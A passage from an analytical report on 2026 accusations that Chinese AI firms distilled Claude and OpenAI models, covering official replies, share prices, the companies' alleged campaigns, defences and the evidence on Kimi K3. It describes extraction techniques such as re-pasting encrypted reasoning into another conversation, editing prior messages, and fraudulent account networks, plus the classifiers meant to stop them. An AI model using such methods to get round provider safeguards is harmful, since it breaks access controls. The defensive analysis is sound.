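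The ministry's final claim was that the United States was using distillation as a pretext to protect a monopoly. It said that Washington had tied the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security, and that some American AI companies abused their strong position by putting unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, in their user agreements. It called these terms *bawang tiaokuan*, or "overlord clauses", an expression for one-sided terms that a stronger party imposes on a weaker one. The ministry suspected that the agencies had issued the advisory partly to endorse them. Xinhua left this passage out of its English report, so foreign readers who relied on that report missed the only place where the ministry came close to addressing whether the distillation was permitted.

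It is also the ministry's best reply to the point about licences, because breaking an illegitimate rule is not a serious offence. But the ministry's only example was geographic restrictions. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China does shut out customers who have no interest in distillation. The separate rule against training competing models applies equally to startups in California and Beijing, and the ministry did not explain why it was unfair.

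There is good evidence that competition was one of Washington's motives. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their summary that the campaigns were "threatening U.S. technological leadership". On the day they published it, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. If he was right, the threat to American leadership is smaller than the agencies suggested. The Huxiu commentary on the three agencies added a commercial motive, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic need high prices to justify their enormous valuations, while Chinese models perform almost as well and cost far less. DeepSeek, for example, had cut its API price by 75 per cent.

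But the agencies could accept nearly all of that and still stand by their complaint, because a motive to complain does not show that the complaint is false. The ministry also did not answer the agencies' military argument. According to Chen and Li, the agencies claimed that distillation was narrowing the technology gap and so improving China's military capabilities and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

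### What the six companies said

Neither ministry named any of the six companies in its reply. That left the companies to answer the specific allegations, such as the claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

The Associated Press asked four of the named companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, for comment. None responded immediately, according to ABC News, which ran the story early on 9 September, American time. The companies had less than a day to answer a long technical document, so their silence at that point means little.

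DeepSeek and Alibaba had also offered no immediate comment on American companies' accusations earlier in the year. Moonshot had already defended Kimi K3 publicly in July. According to a Caixin headline of 10 September, Moonshot was working with IT service providers to expand its services for corporate customers. Caixin published *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) two days later.

The Associated Press listed only the four companies it had contacted as those named in the advisory. It left out MiniMax and StepFun, so its report does not show whether either company commented.

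### Share prices and fundraising

Hong Kong-listed shares in Z.AI, which trades under the name Zhipu, and MiniMax fell sharply on 8 September, the date on the advisory. The advisory could not have caused the falls, because the news was not yet out when they were reported. National Business Daily's *港股应用软件股持续大幅走低，智谱跌超12%，MiniMax跌超8%* (2026) reported them at 14:20 Beijing time, or 2:20 a.m. in Washington. Other Hong Kong software companies were also falling, including some unconnected to the charges.

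Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell again in the following weeks. A Yicai headline of 14 September attributed a steep drop to new financing and signs that large foreign companies were slowing down. Each lost more than 7 per cent the next afternoon, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型“双雄”齐跳水，智谱、MINIMAX均跌超7%* (2026), which gave no cause. On 20 October MiniMax fell by more than 6 per cent and Zhipu by more than 5 per cent, to below 500 Hong Kong dollars, according to Yicai's *港股大模型概念走低* (2026), which also gave no cause.

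Falls of this size were not unusual for Zhipu. Its shares had lost more than 16 per cent on 2 April and more than 10 per cent on 28 April, according to earlier headlines in National Business Daily. Because the share price is so volatile, a fall a week after the advisory is not evidence that the advisory caused it. By contrast, reporters directly linked Alibaba's fall in June to the news of Anthropic's letter.

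The Huxiu essay about the founders did connect the accusations with the companies' value. It argued that investors had paid extra for Chinese AI companies because they believed the companies had developed their models independently, and that the accusations challenged this belief. It predicted that investors would start valuing them as suppliers of domestic AI infrastructure, dependent on funding in yuan and on orders from the Chinese government and Chinese businesses. The accusations could plausibly affect a company's value in this way, particularly if it wants foreign investors. The essay also said that the stock market had already marked the companies down heavily. Share prices had dropped, but the market reports gave other reasons or none.

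### Comment in the Chinese press

Much of the Chinese commentary repeated the Commerce Ministry's arguments. Chen and Li wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chen and Li that Washington was forcing a link between companies' technical work and the Chinese government and military to justify further sanctions.

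The business magazine Caixin made a narrower criticism that is easier to defend. Its article *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026) pointed out, as SecureWorld had, that the agencies gave no evidence for saying that the Chinese government probably knew.

An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disputed the agencies' claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work. He told Feng (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部*, that the claim did not match the public evidence, whether or not the companies had ever used the outputs of American models. He said the evidence showed Chinese companies short of computing power reaching the American level with fewer chips, lower numerical precision and better model designs, and then cutting the cost of running their models. By his argument, a company could have distilled Claude and still owe most of its progress to its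 own engineers, which is close to what Toner told senators in April.

Chen and Li also cited usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models were used more than American ones there for the nineteenth week running, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese. This shows that customers like the models, but it can't show how their developers trained them. The most-used model, with 14.7 trillion tokens that week, came from Tencent, which the agencies had not accused.

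Liu Dian of Fudan University told Feng that the important change was that a dispute between companies over intellectual property and terms of service had become one about national security. The Huxiu commentary on the agencies compared the recommended defences with export controls on chips, which require sellers to check who the final user is. Its author expected American companies' terms of service to become a tool of government policy. The author also predicted that tighter controls would push Chinese companies towards Chinese models and would fail, because knowledge, unlike chips, spreads through papers, code and open weights. But the author conceded that the controls would raise costs for some Chinese companies, which implies that those companies were using the American models.

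The harshest criticism of the accused companies came in the essay on their founders, which Huxiu republished from a social media account on 12 September. Its title translates roughly as "The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid". The author was responding mainly to a long report that Anthropic had published two days earlier, and did not trust Anthropic either. But the author thought the founders had made a serious mistake by treating the distillation of an American model as a breach of contract that could at worst lead to a blocked account or a lawsuit, and by not foreseeing that Anthropic could take the same facts to Congress as a matter of national security.

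The author blamed the industry's incentives as well as the founders. Investment funds last only a few years, and companies need good benchmark scores in time for the next funding round or stock market listing. Nobody is responsible for a political risk that might take ten years to materialise. Engineers worried about whether their accounts would keep working and gave little thought to what else was passing through the system.

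The author contrasted the six companies with ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. According to the essay, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI team on 6 August that the company would not rely on distillation even if it fell behind competitors for a time. The author attributed this policy to the company's experience with TikTok. American pressure had left ByteDance with 19.9 per cent of the app's American business and no control over its operations, so its managers knew how a commercial dispute could become political. Liang Rubo, another ByteDance executive, denied that outside pressure explained the policy and said the company wanted its team to build solid technical foundations.

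The essay also separated three accusations that Anthropic had grouped as "distillation attacks". Training a competing model on Claude's answers breaches a contract, creating accounts with stolen cards and passwords is fraud, and secretly forwarding users' requests to a foreign server deceives them and may expose their data. The author admired the Commerce Ministry for contesting the meaning of distillation instead of the facts. By the essay's own reasoning, though, that reply addresses only the first accusation, since the common use of distillation does not excuse fraud.

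The ministry could not have been answering Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others fed their users' conversations into Claude, because it issued its statement on 9 September, a day before Anthropic made the accusation. Caixin nevertheless printed the ministry's denial directly under its headline about that charge. The essay opposed giving up distillation, and advised Chinese companies to use questions prepared in advance and keep real users' data out of the process. Chinese regulators later raised the question of user data with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

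## How US AI companies responded

On 10 September, two days after the agencies published the advisory, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The accusations fill the last chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long Anthropic report that also covers hackers, spies and fraudsters who used Claude. Anthropic had probably written most of the report before the advisory, so it was hardly a response. On 30 September, OpenAI published an account of a distillation campaign against its own models. That autumn, both companies made their models' reasoning harder to extract, which had some drawbacks for ordinary customers.

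### Anthropic's seven cases

Anthropic gave exchange counts for five of the seven companies. Its account numbers sometimes cover only part of a campaign.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Fraudulent accounts alleged | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | chains of thought for agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level "kernel" code and long tasks |
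| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in the network that relayed customers' requests | chains of thought; answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure | chains of thought; answers to customers using coding tools |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | chains of thought; grading and cleaning of training data; cyber skills |
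| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | reworked coding sessions; grading of answers |
| SenseTime | no figure | no figure | no figure | other people's conversations with Claude, bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | no figure | no figure | no figure | conversations passing through a reseller it allegedly owned |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place over two weeks, or about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's 23 million average about 250,000 a day if its campaign lasted all of May, June and July. In February, Anthropic had attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, so the company now looked like a much heavier user of Claude than it had then.

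Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. In its June letter to two senators, it reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of those came after 1 May, the new total leaves more than 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, over three times the pace in the letter. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to it later. Anthropic says that when it banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

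According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Its engineers allegedly also used Claude for work on the company's training infrastructure and for research on model design. Much of that work is ordinary engineering help, not distillation, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China for any purpose.

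Z.AI allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already taken from Claude. Anthropic says this cleaning made up most of the 3 million exchanges it attributed to Z.AI over ten days in June.

Some services that resell access to Claude keep copies of their users' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition, allegedly bought some of this material. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thought this trade was harder to stop than direct attacks. The requests come from real people doing real work, so the provider has no reason to suspect them when they arrive.

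MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted to collect conversations for training. It may have, but a reseller interested only in fees could have offered the same models.

### How Anthropic traced the traffic

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence", but it does not quantify that confidence. In February, it listed the evidence it uses: IP addresses, request metadata (technical information accompanying a request), the infrastructure behind the accounts, and sometimes confirmation from other companies. It also looks for linked accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

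It is harder to tell which company is behind a group of accounts, because the Chinese companies use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it connected with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The content of the requests may have helped Anthropic learn what the Chinese companies were doing. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program shows Anthropic what the program does. Anthropic also reports why Z.AI's employees switched from one American model to another, which it is unlikely to have learned from metadata. If Anthropic read such requests, that would explain how it knows what happened to some answers after they left its servers, and it might explain how the three agencies learned about quality checks on the Chinese side.

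Anthropic has "high confidence" in the companies' identities but is more careful about their purposes. It says Z.AI "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process, and that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to gather foreign developers' requests for distillation. The evidence for the Xiaomi claim is mostly timing, because the bulk of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending.

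### Differences from the agencies' list

The NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI, as did Anthropic. Only the agencies accused StepFun, and only Anthropic accused SenseTime and the smartphone maker Xiaomi.

Dates may explain the difference over StepFun. The agencies placed its use of Claude between late 2025 and early 2026, whereas Anthropic's distillation chapter covers campaigns it had detected since February. The dates don't explain why the agencies left out Xiaomi, whose alleged campaign ended about five months before the advisory. The agencies may have lacked confidence in the attribution or finished their research too early to include it.

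The agencies' and Anthropic's accounts also differ on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case in its report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is one by Z.AI, which it says Z.AI abandoned.

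### The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed to Claude

The most consequential charge was Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as the work of their own models.

Moonshot forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. It allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests over ten days.

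DeepSeek was allegedly more selective. It searched incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using a programming tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded some of those requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi's customers got answers from its own MiMo models, but the company allegedly saved the conversations and ran them through Claude afterwards.

Customers' requests are useful to a developer because they show what people really ask for, including muddled instructions and half-broken code that are hard to invent. Forwarding them to Claude also gives customers better answers, if Claude is the better model. But at 30,000 a day, the forwarded requests would have made up only about an eighth of Moonshot's average traffic to Claude, so most of the alleged distillation must have used other material.

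Some of the forwarded requests were sensitive. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise had exposed working passwords and internal code from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests containing credentials for a Russian government database, as well as the work of engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

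Anthropic is inconsistent about what the customers knew. It says that Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently" and that users thought they were using Kimi, but also that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It says that DeepSeek forwarded requests without informing its customers, but then that they were "likely not made aware". Anthropic therefore seems to have partly inferred the secrecy. The inference is reasonable, because a company using thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude would have little reason to tell its customers.

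If the allegation is true, Chinese customers' confidential data reached an American company, which read some of it and described it publicly. The allegation was awkward for Beijing in a way that distillation alone was not, and Chinese regulators later took it up.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation the company had stopped in July. The operators wanted the models' hidden chains of thought, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning.

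*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw a little suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the attack's pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

The operators copied OpenAI's encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text, without breaking the encryption. Anthropic had described much the same method three weeks earlier and attributed it to both Moonshot and DeepSeek.

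OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it was unsure whether the rest was related. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

Two American companies had now accused Moonshot of using the same method, which strengthens the case somewhat. But the method alone doesn't show who used it. Outside researchers had reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so others could evidently find it. The two companies also share information about such campaigns, so one company's attribution may have influenced the other's.

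Detection is difficult because accounts used for distillation may each send only a few requests. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. But OpenAI's 4,000 users sent about four suspicious prompts each over two days, and the accounts that relayed Moonshot's customers to Claude averaged fewer than six requests a day. A provider that looks for unusually heavy use, as the agencies recommended, would catch Alibaba's accounts but could easily miss the others. To catch those, it would have to examine the content of the requests or find connections between the accounts.

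### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. By September Claude was summarising its reasoning, which makes copied conversations less valuable, including those sold by resellers. Anthropic had also built classifiers, models that sort requests into acceptable and suspicious, and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5 earlier in the year. Much of this work therefore predates the advisory.

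Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives an early estimate that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the same range as "10 to 100 times lower" but specifies that it refers to reasoning tokens, so a distiller could still collect ordinary answers. The estimate also covers only Anthropic's own platform, whereas the agencies allege that some requests go through cloud providers.

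OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. It trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, using successful past attacks as examples. Classifiers check the request, the answer and any data the model sends to outside software, since reasoning could leak through that data too. OpenAI also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so nobody can simply move it elsewhere.

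OpenAI tested these measures by having six AI models try to extract its models' reasoning, adapting their approach to the target's responses. The attacking models could see only what an outside customer sees. They extracted reasoning from an earlier question in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its September launch defences, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Both the model and the defences had changed, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

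An average of 0.2 per cent may also understate the risk, because distillers can choose the methods that work best. Anthropic described a company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. The risk also depends on whether such techniques keep working, which OpenAI advised other developers to check by recording successful attacks and repeating them after every update.

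### Whether weaker answers make weaker students

The agencies had suggested altering the answers that distillers receive, for example by making the reasoning shallower. OpenAI's November post includes a related experiment, which measured how much worse a student model does if it sees only a summary of the teacher's reasoning.

OpenAI used an "Astra-class" model as the teacher and gave it programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries that customers see, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. These are the scores with the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by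 OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test and stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning was clearly better training material than summaries, which supports OpenAI's decision to hide it. But after reinforcement learning, the student model that saw only summaries still reached about three quarters of the score of the one trained on full reasoning on ExploitBench, and four fifths on SEC-bench Pro, where it had started near zero. A distiller that can do its own reinforcement learning, as the accused companies can, may be able to make up much of what a summary leaves out.

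The result also depended on how many tokens the student models could use for reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, by 18.0 per cent to 13.6 per cent. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods. These are needed because this single experiment used one student model and tested only summaries. Other alterations that the agencies suggested, such as giving a different but correct path to the answer, might work better or worse.

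Good defences can also push distillers towards other providers. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI allegedly tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards made the results poor. Anthropic says that Z.AI's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought these had weaker safeguards. They allegedly used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus to grade its solutions.

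### The cost to honest customers

A customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would probably not notice the secret alterations that the agencies recommended. Many of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI describe lead to a refusal or a blocked request, which the customer can notice more easily and complain about.

Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers may have to pay for blocked requests. The error rate is low, but an AI agent can send hundreds of requests in one job. If it sends 200 and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18 per cent of such jobs will have at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a few customers whose work resembles distillation would be blocked often,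 while most would never notice.

OpenAI's post doesn't include a comparable error rate, 日本時事新聞 noted.

Summarising the model's reasoning for everyone avoids wrongly singling people out, but every customer then loses the full reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) objected that users pay for this reasoning and need it to find where an automated process went wrong. O'Shei conceded that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable. But it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it a mistake can go unnoticed for longer. This seems to me the strongest complaint against the new defences, because it applies even when they work perfectly.

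Developers have also had to change their software. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because distillers often make such edits to get the model to reveal that reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that follows an edited message. Honest developers often edit conversations too, for instance to replace a long exchange with a summary or shorten a tool's output. GPT-6.2 must then redo its reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening one.

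### Accounts, resellers and shared intelligence

Both companies also made it harder to get and keep an account. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity if they appear to be reselling Claude or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to trace networks of accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against the whole network at once.

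After the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its signup controls and expanded its monitoring. It now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, after a sharp rise over the summer. Its new usage policies, in force since 20 November, require companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. Few other measures target the trade in other people's conversations, but transfer stations that already break the rules are unlikely to seek approval.

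OpenAI shared what it had learned in July with the Frontier Model Forum and others, and said other companies' models had the same vulnerability. The agencies had asked for this kind of cooperation. To cover all the routes they described, it would also have to include SpaceX, which makes Grok, and cloud companies such as Amazon that sell other developers' models.

In February, Google described distilling Gemini as intellectual property theft but did not blame any country, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. By the end of September, Johnson reported, Google's security experts and others in the industry were saying that Chinese companies used black and grey markets to acquire thousands of accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

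Microsoft had taken a different position before the advisory, when it signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defending legitimate distillation. Huang published the letter on 24 July, and Meta, Dell and the AI platform Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories placed distillation in an open-source tradition going back to the 1980s, according to Caixin Global. They wanted the government to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction and avoid sweeping restrictions. On 10 August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation in training.

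### Safety and commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit commercially if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors, which sell similar services for much less. China's Commerce Ministry had made the suppression of competition a central complaint in its reply to the advisory. OpenAI's November post gives critics more grounds for this complaint, because the company supported both sanctions on foreign organisations that extract American models' capabilities and tighter chip export controls. Chip controls would hold back every Chinese developer, including any that had never distilled an American model.

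The companies reply that distillation is a safety problem. A provider can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a model distilled from it may learn its skills without learning to refuse. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. OpenAI's experiment gives this some support, since the distilled models learned from programming and defensive work and could then exploit software weaknesses.

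Anthropic's main example is Z.AI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported Anthropic's warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at producing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distillation.

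The safety argument is serious, even though the companies making it stand to profit. The signatories of Huang's letter have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who train models. But the safety argument doesn't justify everything the companies want. OpenAI's new policies forbid customers to use its outputs to create training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own, however good the competitor's safeguards are. A company that independently developed a model with dangerous hacking skills and released it without safeguards would create the same risk without breaking OpenAI's rules.

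## Whether the evidence supports the accusations

The US agencies and the American AI companies claimed that the Chinese developers took answers from American models in breach of the terms of use, trained their own models on those answers, and owed much of their models' strength to this training. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next, because a company could take millions of answers and throw most of them away, or train on them and gain little.

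The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A provider's account records can show who collected its model's answers. Only the developer's training data can show for certain what a model was trained on, although patterns in the finished model's output may indicate which model's answers were used. Measuring how much those answers helped would require training a copy of the model without them, which nobody outside the developer can do.

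### Access to the American models

The best-supported accusation on the public record is that Chinese companies took the models' answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies have all made it, although they share information and none of them has published the account records. The accused companies have said very little to contradict them.

Some evidence comes from the notes to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement for the model, which explain how the company compared K3 with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot copied some of Fable's scores from public leaderboards but reported its own results for other tests. It wrote that on SWE Marathon, a long programming test, Fable "hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in our evaluation". A fallback happens when Fable's filters flag a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

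Moonshot, or someone testing for it, was using Fable before K3 came out, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. This doesn't prove a breach of Anthropic's terms, because a testing firm elsewhere could have run the tests lawfully, and Moonshot credited a third party with one set of Fable's results. Testing a competitor's model is also not distillation. But the tests make it harder to argue that Moonshot couldn't get access to Fable.

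### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is one of the largest open-weight models ever released. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had used Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). He said the US government had intelligence to this effect (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026), but he did not publish it. Several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

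The best-known reply came the next day from Moonshot employee Randy Xian (华尔街见闻 spells his surname Xia). He wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

Both of Xian's dates are questionable. Anthropic first released Fable to the public on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June and Anthropic suspended access. The date Xian used, 1 July, is when Anthropic restored access worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). K3 came out on 16 July in the US, which was early on 17 July in Beijing.

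The gap between the two launches was therefore 37 days. The public could use Fable for only about 18 of those days, three in June and fifteen in July, because of the suspension. Some customers had tested Fable before its launch, and a small group of companies had been using a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. The agencies did not allege that Moonshot got early access through any of these customers or companies.

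Even with the right dates, Xian's argument assumes that Moonshot would have had to build the whole model after Fable appeared. Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. This takes months, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, before Fable existed. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions comes later and can be quick. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 solutions written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips and raised the model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 27 to 50 per cent. K3 is nearly ninety times larger, but a few weeks would be long enough for some fine-tuning.

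Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3, though it could help later models. In his account, a developer uses a stronger model's answers mainly for an initial round of fine-tuning, then has to generate and filter more data and refine the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Answers collected in July would have arrived too late to go through that process before a mid-July launch.

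Lambert also doubted that Chinese companies could afford to have Fable grade their models' work during reinforcement learning, when a model may make millions of attempts. Cost would matter much less for fine-tuning, which he says typically uses around a million prompts. If each answer were 8,000 tokens long, the full set would cost about $400,000 at Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, and resellers charge less. The short time available is therefore a better reason for doubt than the cost.

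In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Lambert about Fable. He thought distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but far from all of it. He offered little evidence for singling out Fable over older Claude models.

The agencies repeated the accusation in September without discussing the timing problem. Anthropic's report two days later didn't support the accusation, because its account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable.

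A lack of records is unlikely to explain that omission. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it would keep all traffic to the model for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. On the day Kratsios made his accusation, Anthropic should still have had every request since Fable's return on 1 July.

Moonshot could have bought copies of other people's Fable conversations, which would look like ordinary use in Anthropic's records. After the restrictions ended, Lawfare wrote that China's grey market was probably already working to supply Fable to paying customers, which would also produce logs for distillation. Fable's filters pass suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, which could have lowered the quality of the data Moonshot collected. The government may have intelligence from inside Moonshot that settles the question. The public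 evidence makes it plausible that Moonshot distilled Claude, but gives little reason to think that Fable contributed much to K3.

### Moonshot's account of K3's design

Moonshot's most direct denial came before Kratsios's accusation. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, responded to rumours that K3 was "a distilled small model". He said K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture, not from copying existing models, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Three days later, The News International reported that the company had not commented on the American accusation.

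Huang gave three technical reasons for K3's performance:

- **A better optimizer.** The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Huang said Moonshot's version got as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as others would from 40 trillion. Moonshot had already used MuonClip, apparently the same optimizer, for the K2 models, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 acheivement on HLE*.
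- **Linear attention.** In an ordinary language model, each token is compared with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention replaces most of these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. Huang said that a tenfold longer text therefore raised the training cost only tenfold.
- **Attention residuals.** A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer normally receives the accumulated results of all the layers before it. K3's layers can pick out the earlier results they need. Huang said this kept training stable at K3's size and made the model 25 per cent more efficient to run.

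K3 is also divided into 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time. Moonshot says all these changes, together with "refined training and data recipes", made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, thought this design refuted the accusation. He called K3 an original large-scale architecture built from scratch, not a compressed imitation of other models, according to *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026) in 科技日报, China's official science newspaper. The article added that Moonshot had published K3's main technical details, whereas Claude and GPT are close to black boxes.

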